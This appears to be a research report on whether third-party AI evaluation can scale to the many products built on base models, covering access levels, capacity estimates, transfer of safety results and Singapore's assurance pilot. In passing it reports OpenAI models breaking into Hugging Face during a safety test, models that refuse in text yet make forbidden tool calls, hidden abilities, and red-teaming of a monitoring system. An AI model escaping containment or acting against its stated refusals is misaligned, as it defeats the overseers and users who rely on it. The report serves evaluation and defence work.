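# Scaling third-party AI evaluation to the number of products in use

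## What is a third-party AI evaluation, and how is one done today?

In a third-party AI evaluation, an independent organisation tests another company's AI model or product and reports the results. The tests may examine what the system can do (such as whether it could help someone break into a power company's network), how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Government institutes and a few specialist organisations do most of this work, and they concentrate on the most capable models. They usually run bespoke evaluations, each designed for one model or client, with its own contract and methods. Companies build far more products on these models, and whether third-party evaluation can cover those products is an open problem.

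*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest set of definitions. Several of its nearly fifty authors work at evaluation organisations, so the paper draws on direct experience of the practice and also argues for more of it. It defines "evaluation" as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Verification is the narrower task of confirming one particular claim, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. An audit is a systematic examination of a company's claims and practices against stated criteria, and may include testing the model.

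Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a standard. Accreditation is formal recognition that the evaluator or certifier is competent and impartial. Companies routinely obtain certificates for their information security, for instance under the ISO 27001 standard. But in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), the UK's AI Security Institute judged the science too young for a test result to certify that an AI system was safe. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), California passed its law for designating qualified evaluators only in September 2026.

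An evaluation also depends on whether it tests a base model or a product. A base model is the general-purpose model that a product runs on, and the product is what people use. Suppose a bank wants an assistant to answer its customers' questions. It rents a base model from a developer and instructs it to discuss the bank's accounts but never recommend an investment. It connects the model to its own documents and to tools that look up a balance or freeze a card, adds a filter, and puts a chat window on its website. An evaluator of the base model might ask whether it can write working malware, while an evaluator of the bank's assistant would want to know whether it quotes the right overdraft fee and whether a stranger can talk it into revealing somebody else's balance. Kalkar and colleagues want every finding tied to a defined service, with its version, tools and users on record, and never to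 a brand or a family of models. They give the example of a single model that both screens job applicants and drafts emails, where perhaps only the screening needs an outside evaluator.

### Who counts as a third party

First-party testing of an AI model is done by the developer's own staff, second-party testing by a contractor the developer hires, and third-party testing by someone independent of the developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, treats these as points on a spectrum. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) draws a sharper line, tying a third party's independence to a lack of "commercial and contractual entanglement" with the developer.

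By that standard, much of what the industry calls third-party testing is second-party, because the developer picks the evaluator, signs a contract with it and sometimes pays it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, applies the term "third-party" even to outside experts who fill a gap in a developer's own testing team.

Under the strict reading, an evaluator has no contract with the developer and sees only what any paying customer sees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that this is enough to reveal the more serious risks. Many evaluators would rather allow contracts but restrict their terms. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The conditions allow an ordinary fee, but a developer may not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it,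 or make any payment depend on the findings. The evaluator also keeps full editorial control.

The consulting firm Accenture is harder to classify. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic named it as an evaluator and said that each of the two companies expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture looks like a second party under the California definition, however good its work, but under the evaluators' own definition its status depends on how much other business it does with Anthropic.

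### The main kinds of test

Evaluators choose among five main kinds of test, and often combine them:

- An automated benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that software, often a second language model, grades.
- In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers attack the system as a malicious user would, to find out where its safeguards fail.
- An agent task gives the model tools and a goal that takes many steps to reach, such as finding a "flag" that testers have hidden in a target computer.
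- A human-uplift study measures how much better people do a task with the model than with an ordinary aid such as internet search.
- In an expert assessment, specialists judge whether the model can do their kind of work at a professional level.

These differ greatly in the time and effort they take. In 2024 the UK institute was piloting three tiers. Automated tests took a few days to run. A middle tier, with hand-tuned prompts and some red-teaming, took one to two weeks. Full red-teaming by experts, sometimes with an uplift study, could take several weeks. A worrying result in one tier triggered the next. The institute left open how far the quicker tests can replace the slower ones. New evaluators will probably start with the quicker tests, according to the *Best Practice* guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries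 and the European Union. The guidance covers only automated evaluation.

### A pre-release engagement, step by step

Taken together, published accounts describe a rough sequence: contract, access, threat model, test design, elicitation, runs, interpretation, report and company response. Lawyers and software engineers can handle several of these steps, but the threat model, test design, elicitation and interpretation depend on specialists who are hard to find.

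The developer and the evaluator first negotiate a contract that covers the scope of the tests, what the evaluator may see and who decides on publication. Brundage and colleagues report that the two sides almost always negotiate it case by case and keep it confidential. Participation is mostly voluntary, so the developer has more bargaining power. Kalkar and colleagues report that the leading companies largely dictate what evaluators assess, who does the assessing and what the public learns.

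Evaluators can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs to the model through an API, the interface that outside software uses to reach it, and reads the outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of how the model works, such as the reasoning it writes out before it answers. White-box access extends to the weights, the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. An evaluator may also ask for internal documents, or for a "helpful-only" version of the model with weaker safeguards. Most evaluations have had access at or near the black-box level. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators have typically tested a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, through an API. In some cases they had days rather than weeks to do so, as Axios reported in *The people testing AI for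 danger can't keep up* (2026). Some evaluators have had more access. When METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, it received unredacted internal material, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

The threat model describes who might do harm with the system, how, and which of the model's abilities would make the difference. If the worry is an amateur who wants to attack an electricity grid, the evaluator has to know where amateurs currently get stuck, because the model adds danger mainly by getting them past that point. The test prompts should resemble an amateur's, and the UK institute suggested in 2024 that evaluators could take them from records of real users. This work requires experts in the relevant kind of attack, and some of what they need to know is too sensitive to share widely. Brundage and colleagues note that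 companies and evaluators seldom publish substantive threat models, so outsiders have little chance to check this step.

The evaluator uses the threat model to write a test protocol, which fixes the test items, prompts, tools, number of runs and scoring. The hard part is ensuring construct validity, meaning that the test measures what its designers say it measures. The Frontier Model Forum gives two examples of failure. A quiz on pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology and reveal little about the ability to make a weapon. A capture-the-flag exercise may measure cleverness at puzzles more than skill at real intrusion. Spotting either problem takes someone who understands both measurement and the subject. The evaluator also needs a baseline, such as the score of human experts or of an earlier model, because a score of 10% could be poor or alarming depending on the test.

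Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model that fails a task at first may pass with better instructions, extra training in the subject, or scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets it use tools and try again after an error. An evaluator who does too little elicitation will understate the risk. If testers tune their set-up on the same tasks they later score, they will overstate the model's ability, so careful testers keep two separate sets of tasks. Nobody knows quite how much elicitation is enough. In 2024 the UK institute admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined attacker might.

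Running an evaluation is mostly engineering. Evaluators use software such as Inspect, an open-source program from the UK institute, to give the model the test items and record the scores. Many problems still arise, and Brundage and colleagues mention interface bugs that appear only after hours of testing, very low usage limits, and developers who update the model partway through, which invalidates the earlier results.

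Someone then has to interpret the scores. The worst behaviour testers produce is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do, so a clean result is weaker evidence than it looks. Competent people can also interpret the same evidence differently. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's own risk analysis rather than testing a single model. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

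The findings may reach the public as a full report or as a line in the developer's system card, the document in which a company describes a new model and its risks. Many system cards mention outside evaluators only in general terms. Even a detailed report can leave out important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended on the missing material, but readers can't retrace much of its reasoning.

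In the last step, the developer responds to the findings. According to Brundage and colleagues, government testers in the UK and US have found safety problems that developers then addressed before release, which is the best evidence that these evaluations lead to changes. To avoid relying on goodwill alone, Charnock and colleagues would make a senior employee formally accountable for the response and have the company publish which recommendations it plans to adopt.

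### Who does this work in late 2026

The two best-known government testers are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year at the start of 2026, and CAISI had substantially less. Among the private and non-profit evaluators, METR studies what models can do on their own and how much they speed up AI research, Apollo Research looks for deception, SecureBio covers biological risks, and Irregular tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. At the start of 2026, METR had between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo had 15 to 20, and dedicated safety evaluators probably employed a few hundred people in total. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

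Some evaluators have also begun to work inside the developers' offices. METR piloted this in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model shortly before release comes too late for problems that start during development. In October, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and listed SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. The METR team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo and the research company Goodfire.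 In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz approved of the choice of partners but objected that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

All of these arrangements give evaluators deeper access to a handful of companies. None of them covers the bank and its assistant. Brundage and colleagues explicitly exclude companies that only deploy someone else's model, and Kalkar and colleagues observe that such companies rarely get the information they would need from developers to evaluate a product in the setting where people use it.

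## How large is the gap between testing capacity and the products in use?

Third-party evaluators had enough staff at the start of 2026 to complete perhaps a few hundred full engagements a year. If companies run 100,000 products built on AI models and materially change each one four times a year, testing every version would take 400,000 engagements a year. The capacity figure is a rough estimate from published staff numbers. The 400,000 depends on a guess about how many products exist, so the trend in the ratio between the two matters more than its starting value.

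### Counting evaluators and products

Brundage and colleagues' figure of a few hundred people covers those who work full-time on testing frontier models for safety. It excludes conventional security auditors, who check a company's networks and seldom look at how its AI behaves.

The output of these few hundred people is harder to establish. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* identified who carried out each evaluation cited in 75 public system cards. Developers did 68% of the 519 evaluations in-house, which leaves about 166 done by anyone else, or roughly two per system card. The true number is probably higher, because developers and evaluators disclose only part of what they do, and some work never reaches a system card. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician quoted by Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, says he has audited around 30 AI companies.

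Products are even harder to count, because each obvious source lists something slightly different. A repository of open models includes many that never become products. An app marketplace lists whatever developers have uploaded, whether or not anyone uses it, and omits products such as an assistant that a bank runs on its own website. An official register of AI medical devices lists products, but only in one regulated field, and many of those devices analyze scans without a general-purpose model.

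Company surveys better reflect ordinary AI products. MSP Channel's *Over 70% of global organisations are developing AI applications* reports on a survey by Applause, which sells software testing. Over 70% of the developers and quality-assurance staff who answered said their organisation was building AI applications or features, and 55% named chatbots and customer-support tools as the main kind. Only a third of organisations used rigorous methods such as red-teaming. These percentages don't give the total number of products, and Applause has an interest in making testing look neglected. Still, the bank's assistant seems to be a fairly typical product.

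### A worked estimate

Suppose 20 evaluation organisations each complete 25 engagements a year, for a total of 500. With 400,000 product versions to evaluate, there would be 800 versions for every engagement.

Published figures can replace part of the supply estimate. If "a few hundred" staff means 300, and half of them run engagements while the rest do research, build tools or manage, those 150 people would form 25 teams of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for developers, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. A team working 220 days a year could then do 11 engagements, and all the teams together 275. On these figures, demand is about 1,450 times supply. The supply figure is still generous, since the 20 days cover only the evaluators' time with the model and not the contract, the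 threat model or the report.

Hiring would narrow the gap but not close it. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) used LinkedIn profiles to estimate that about 1,121 of the 3.27 million employees at 403 consulting firms could do technical machine-learning research, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165. If all of them left their current work and joined six-person teams, capacity would rise to about 2,330 engagements a year. Demand would still be about 170 times supply, or between 66 and 540 times across the interval.

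| Case | Engagements possible per year | Engagements needed per year | Needed ÷ possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers: 20 evaluators, 25 engagements each | 500 | 400,000 | 800 |
| 300 staff, 20 business days per engagement | 275 | 400,000 | about 1,450 |
| 300 staff, 5 business days per engagement | 1,100 | 400,000 | about 360 |
| 300 staff plus all the consultancy researchers, 20 days | about 2,330 | 400,000 | about 170 |
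| 300 staff, 20 days, only 1% of products tested | 275 | 4,000 | about 15 |
| 300 staff plus the consultancy researchers, 20 days, 1% of products | about 2,330 | 4,000 | about 1.7 |

The product count is the least reliable input, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. Even with only 10,000 products, demand would be about 145 times what 300 staff could do. By the same arithmetic, those staff could keep up with about 70 products if each changed four times a year.

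The number of updates matters just as much, and four may be too low. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to reassess a finding whenever a new version of the underlying model goes into use and after any transformative change to the technology around it. A bank that never changed its own instructions would still need a reassessment each time it moved to a new base model.

Cost can be estimated in the same way. The consultancies that Schons and colleagues tried out charged between $45 and $350 an hour. Six people working for 20 days put in 960 hours, so the labour for one engagement would cost roughly $43,000 to $336,000, before any computing. Testing all 400,000 versions would cost between $17 billion and $134 billion a year. The investment that Anthropic and Accenture expect to make in evaluating frontier models comes to at least $400 million a year combined. If they spent all of it on products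 instead, it would pay for between 1,200 and 9,300 engagements a year. The higher number would need about 5,000 full-time people, well above the top of the range that Schons and colleagues give for the whole consulting sector, so at the lowest hourly rate the supply of qualified people would limit testing before money did.

### Strain at the frontier

Evaluators already struggle with the handful of companies they cover. Brundage and colleagues think evaluators could not immediately meet the demand if every frontier developer asked for the deepest kind of audit at once, though lighter audits for all of these developers are probably feasible.

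Evaluators are most visibly short of time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU code's 20 business days with the time evaluators had received. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's 2025 model. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they seldom have time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat a failed run.

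In July 2026, testers told Axios that they often share a single rate-limited connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage cap. With so little time before release, a large evaluation may then be impossible, however many staff the evaluator has. Brundage and colleagues add that an overloaded provider sometimes switches to a weaker version of the model without telling anyone, so the evaluator may not know which model produced the scores.

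Testing also costs more than it used to, because longer and more realistic tasks use more computing power. Containment has become harder too. Shortly before the Axios article appeared, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, during a safety test and without a human directing them. Evaluators who give a capable model tools and a hacking task now need an environment it can't escape, and few small organisations can build one cheaply.

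Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes the short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks to the fact that developers let evaluators in voluntarily. "As a result," he told Axios, "you have to stay on their good side." This is a convincing explanation for the short windows and limited access, which developers could change immediately, but less so for the expense, because a long test uses a lot of computing no matter who sets the terms.

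### What the proposed access levels permit

Evaluators and developers have lacked a common way to describe how much access an evaluation includes. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels for tests of dangerous capabilities. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time, and they match each one to a standard in the EU code.

Access Level 1 (AL1) allows black-box testing before release. The evaluator can query saved checkpoints and a helpful-only version, read the model's written reasoning, and switch its safety filters on or off. Brundage and colleagues would count reading the written reasoning as gray-box access. The developer also shares the model's standing instructions, a list of its tools and permissions, an outline of the sensitive topics in its training data, and statements about what the developer's own tests found. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 might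 suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk.

AL2 adds gray-box access. Evaluators can fine-tune the model (train it further on data they choose), which often brings out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. They can also see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. These give more precise results from fewer runs, so deeper access can save some time and computing. The developer also explains its own test methods in detail. This level would suit a model that is much more capable than the last one.

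At AL3, the evaluator has white-box access to the model's internal calculations and can look for signs that the model is hiding an ability. The evaluator also gets a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and more than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues reserve AL3 for step changes in capability and for release decisions that depend on the result. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried this kind of access on a closed commercial model.

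The paper describes AL2 as "clearly within reach" for developers because existing technical and legal safeguards can handle most of the security risk. But AL1, the lowest level, requires at least 20 business days, so the one-week engagements of 2025 did not meet it.

The information needed to evaluate a product is split between two companies. The bank can show an evaluator its instructions, its documents and the limits on its card-freezing tool. Only the developer can explain how it trained the base model or what its filters block, and it may see little reason to do so for each of its many business customers.

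### What money and automation can relieve

Computing power is the easiest shortage to fix with money, but the type of funding matters. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and three international joint testing exercises, and found that existing arrangements let more people take part but give them little authority over the evaluation. An evaluator who relies on time-limited credits can run a test this year but may not be able to repeat it next year. The paper therefore calls for computing power that evaluators control and lasting access to the models.

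Money buys expertise less reliably. Schons and colleagues approached 97 companies and, as a trial, gave eight of them three days to build and test a method for removing knowledge from a model in stages. Three did excellent work, two earned a conditional recommendation and three failed, which is encouraging given how few of the firms had ever done safety research. But even the good ones wanted a senior researcher from outside to set the goals and direct the work. Consultants could multiply what an experienced evaluator gets done, but would probably not replace one.

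The same study gave the task to AI agents running GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and all failed, scoring between 30% and 40%. Those models date from the summer of 2025, so the result is a poor guide to what agents can do now. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 report by METR researchers on current models, adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to invent new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. If that holds more widely, automation will reduce the work of running tests long before it reduces the work of designing them.

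People who use AI products can also test them without being hired to. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) estimated that about a billion people were using general-purpose AI, in more languages than any company's testing team speaks fluently. It proposes giving users, journalists and researchers a standard way to report flaws, with legal protection and rewards. Their reports could reveal problems in products that no evaluator would ever reach. However, this works only after release, and a product without reports may be safe or may just have few users who look for flaws.

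Evaluators need new test items as AI systems master the old ones, and money only partly solves this problem. A co-founder of the red-teaming company Armadin said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that its agents had surpassed every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks. Harder items are expensive. The head of another evaluator, EquiStamp, told Axios that it had received a request for a benchmark in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

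Test questions for an ordinary product are easy to write, but they may not suit similar products. A set about overdraft fees written for one bank, for example, may be wrong for another that charges different fees. Automation looks more promising here because each bank's own documents contain the correct answers, and a model could draft questions from them for a person to check.

More money would help least with access and time. An evaluator can't buy access from a company that doesn't want to give it, and a payment from that company would raise doubts about the evaluator's independence. Only the developer can extend the testing window, and doing so delays the release. Charnock and colleagues point out that during a longer window of 20 days, the developer may keep changing the model until the version being tested no longer resembles the one it releases. Faster, automated runs would let evaluators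 do more in a short window, unless they quickly reach the usage cap.

### Do most products need an outside test?

One objection to the 400,000 figure is that most of those products don't need an outside evaluator, since many of them summarise meetings or suggest subject lines for emails. Kalkar and colleagues, who favour more independent evaluation, agree that not every AI tool requires it. They would first ask whether a tool needs an evaluation in its particular use, and then whether an outsider has to do it. A developer's own tests, or compliance with existing industry rules, can sometimes be enough. The answer would depend on how severe and reversible the harm could be, whether the product handles sensitive data, how much it does without a human, whom it affects and whether those people can contest its decisions.

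The usual argument for testing all such products is that most people meet AI through them, but this is a weak argument. Miriam Vogel, who heads the non-profit EqualAI, told Axios that people deal with banks, social media platforms and news organisations that deploy AI much more than with the companies that build it. This shows that many people are exposed, but not that anything serious happens to them, and a product whose only fault is writing a million slightly clumsy emails doesn't justify a month of testing by a team of six.

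The bank's assistant is a better argument against testing only base models. Besides answering questions about fees, it can look up balances and freeze cards, so it handles sensitive data and could leave a customer without money. A rule that sorts products by type would probably misclassify it, because it sounds harmless when described as a chatbot that answers questions about fees.

The objection therefore removes most of the demand, but a shortage remains. If only one product in a hundred needed an outside test, present staff would still face about 15 times as much work as they could do. Adding every consultancy researcher would lower that ratio to 1.7, close enough that shorter tests or fewer retests might cover the rest. But someone would first have to identify the 1,000 products that need testing among 100,000, using a check quick enough to run on all of them.

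## How much of a base model's evaluation carries over to the products built on it?

Many products run on the same few base models, so the easiest way to reduce the workload is to test each base model thoroughly once, then test each product only for what its maker has added or changed. In a Singapore pilot, many product tests took 50 to 100 hours of work, compared with about 960 hours for a full base-model evaluation.

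Evaluating the base model saves work only if the results carry over to the products built on it. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 95% of requests for help with fraud, and a bank builds an assistant on that model. The bank can rely on that number only if the assistant still refuses about 95% of such requests after the bank has added instructions, documents, tools and a filter. A weaker connection would also help. If the safest model usually made the safest product, the bank could use developers' results to choose a model, though it would still have to measure how safe its own assistant was. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some support to this weaker connection, but they contradict the assumption that refusal rates stay about the same.

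### How changes to a model affect its safety

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the base model's safety results may no longer hold. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that it can remove a model's safety training even when the new data contain nothing harmful. They also found that trivial changes to the set-up produced surprisingly different safety scores.

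A later experiment by some of the same researchers had less alarming results. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models on five harmless datasets, such as school maths problems, and asked the resulting models 1,840 unsafe questions. Safety generally fell during the first two passes through the data and then recovered. By the end, only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, was more harmful on average than at the start. The two largest were about as harmful as before, and Qwen-3-4B, which had been fairly harmful at the start, was safer.

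Some of these scores are unreliable, though. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered an unsafe question with a single letter, and the automated judge marked many of those letters as unsafe. The conclusions also depended on which questions and judge were used. A bank that fine-tunes its model therefore can't assume the refusal rate will stay the same, or predict which way it will move. It has to run the refusal tests again and read some of the answers.

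Many products leave the model unchanged and alter only what surrounds it, such as the tools it can use. Tools matter a great deal because a model that refuses a request in chat may still act on it when given tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in three versions: plain chat, chat with tools (one of which could start a wire transfer), and chat with tools plus pressure to comply. Software checked every tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as going ahead without a required approval. In the second version, the five open models tested made unsafe tool calls on 10% to 52% of the harmful requests they had refused in plain chat. Llama-3.1-70B had the highest refusal rate in chat, 76%, but it made an unsafe call on 23% of the requests it had refused.

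These figures may overstate the effect of tools alone, since the second version also specified which tool to use. The lowest figure, for Command R 7B, understates the effect, because the model used a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and all of those calls were unsafe.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for an explanation inside the models, and in each one they found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal. With tools present, the pattern was weaker in four of the five models, and a weaker pattern made an unsafe call more likely. But restoring it to its plain-chat strength prevented only a minority of unsafe calls in most models, mainly by stopping the model from using tools at all. An evaluator therefore can't check this pattern once in the base model and rely on the result for every product.

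A product's instructions can change how often its model makes unsafe tool calls after a refusal by a lot. When Gupta and colleagues added safety reminders, this rate fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma-3-27B and from 37% to 11% for Llama-3.1-70B, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral-7B. Instructions that encouraged tool use nearly doubled Mistral's rate, to 49%.

Larger models are sensitive to instructions too. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models that were at or near the frontier in early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in 17,420 runs. They varied the instructions and measured how often each model avoided forbidden tool calls. The rate varied by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and by 57 for the most sensitive. Even with safety reminders, there were 219 cases in which a model refused the request in its text but carried it out through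 tool calls.

The same experiment shows how a product can be safer than its base model. In some runs, Cartagena and Teixeira placed rules between the model and its tools to block forbidden calls and remove personal data from the results. All six models leaked less personal data with the rules in place. The models attempted forbidden calls just as often, so the improvement came from the rules, not the models. The researchers tested their own software, so an independent replication would be useful. They also cite earlier work in which attackers combined harmless-looking calls into a harmful sequence more than 90% of the time, which a filter that checks one call at a time could miss. Still, test results for a filter are easier to reuse than a model's refusal rate, because an evaluator can test the filter separately and many products can share it.

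Giving a model trusted documents can make its answers less safe. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without the five most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. With the paragraphs, unsafe answers rose sharply in eight of the models but hardly changed in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and most of those answers came from paragraphs that contained no harmful answer. In one case, a model turned a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit.

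*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested the possible causes separately, using newer but still small models. Five models were asked 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, a document containing the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. The models gave the harmful answer far more often when a document contained it. Ministral-3-8B's rate rose from 26% to 91%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 6% to 41%. Documents on the same topic had mixed effects, so the danger of harmless documents seems to depend on the model. Random documents led to the safest behaviour, with the harmful answer appearing at most 3.2% of the time. The models' safeguards may not be the reason, since a model told to work from irrelevant documents may fail to find an answer.

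There is less evidence on other changes. Companies that run open models often compress them, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Gupta et al. and Vishnubhotla et al. both worked at 16-bit precision, so a bank can't use their figures to predict how a 4-bit copy will behave.

In late 2024, Singapore ran a red-teaming exercise in which experts from nine Asian countries tested models in their own languages. They found cultural bias, most often about gender, in everyday use as well as under attack. The exercise didn't separate the effect of language from that of culture. There is even less evidence about user groups than about languages. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) cite a count from December 2023 in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact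 with it. They argue that current benchmarks can't give assurance about different groups of users.

### Which results carry over best

Evaluation results on dangerous knowledge probably carry over best. Instructions and filters can hide this knowledge but don't remove it, so a customer who gets past them reaches the same model that the developer's evaluators tested. Likewise, if skilled evaluators couldn't get a model to write working malware, giving it a bank's fee tables shouldn't make it able to. None of these experiments followed a dangerous-capability result from a base model into real products, so this is more an argument than a finding. The argument also depends on strong elicitation, and it fails when a product supplies what the model lacked, as the documents did for Ministral.

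Models' safety rankings partly carry over. An and colleagues found that, with one exception, models ranked in roughly the same order when they worked from documents as when they didn't. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's test, the two safest models without documents were also the safest with them, but Qwen-2.5-7B fell from third place to last when the documents contained the answer. A ranking can help a bank choose between models, but it is weak evidence of how safe the finished assistant will be.

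Refusal rates and attack results both carry over badly. An and colleagues found that prompts which broke a model's safeguards in ordinary chat failed once the model was working from documents. The bank's assistant could therefore withstand a list of attacks that worked on the base model and still be vulnerable, because an attacker would write new ones suited to the assistant.

Accuracy on a particular subject depends mostly on the product. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also gave their five models 1,000 harmless factual questions, and the choice of model made much less difference than the material it received. The models answered 4% to 10% correctly without documents, 82% to 92% with the right document, and only 20% to 33% with distracting text mixed in. The consequences of an error also depend on the product. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's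 AI Safety Institute, points out that a base model might invent a historical fact, whereas a customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy, and one with more autonomy might pay out the wrong refund.

Some properties of a product can't be tested on its base model, so evaluators have no earlier result to reuse. For example, a base model has no customers, so evaluators can't test whether it would show one customer another's account balance.

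### Singapore's tests of finished products

In February 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that IMDA owns, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to try out this kind of product testing. The pilot paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Some pairs found each other, and the foundation matched the rest. About half of the participants were based in Singapore. Each application had to be in use or intended for use, and the tester had to examine the application, not just the underlying model.

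AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes tests of AI applications, twelve of which served an organisation's own staff and five the public. Most deployers worried about inaccurate answers, and the next most common concerns were breaches of their industry's rules and harmful content. At Standard Chartered, a bank, the accounting firm PwC tested a tool that drafts emails for wealth managers to send to clients. The bank was concerned about breaking the rules on investment advice, and PwC measured how often the drafts invented or contradicted facts and how much they varied for the same input.

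Testers seldom used ready-made benchmarks, except for harmful content. More often, they wrote questions for the particular application or simulated unusual situations. The most common difficulty was finding suitable test data, which 13 of the 17 pairs reported. Participants also learned to test the steps inside an application. At Changi General Hospital, where a tool summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up, the tester checked the extracted facts and the recommendation separately. Human experts were needed at every stage, from choosing the risks to interpreting the results.

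Many of the pilot's tests took 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, including time spent by both the tester's and the deployer's staff. A few took hundreds of hours. At 50 to 100 hours per test, the 150 people who could complete 275 deep engagements a year could instead test between 2,640 and 5,280 product versions. That is roughly enough if 1% of products required an outside test, which would mean testing 4,000 versions a year, but far too few if all products did, which would mean testing 400,000. The pilot also used firms such as PwC, which are not included in the count of frontier safety evaluators, so more people may be available for this work.

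But these tests were fairly small, mostly a few hundred cases, and the organisers never asked for the results. The pilot therefore shows that outsiders can test a product in this time, but not how many serious faults they found or missed.

The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. The sandbox doesn't certify anything. According to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), each engagement lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study. Under the terms in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the foundation introduces deployers to testers for free, the testers may charge a fee, and the results stay confidential.

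AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026. That total appears to include the pilot's 17, because the latest group added 13. One of the new tests covered an internal chatbot at the technology arm of Kasikorn, a Thai banking group, in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. Testing 30 applications in 15 months has provided useful experience, but at that pace the sandbox will never cover more than a small fraction of the market.

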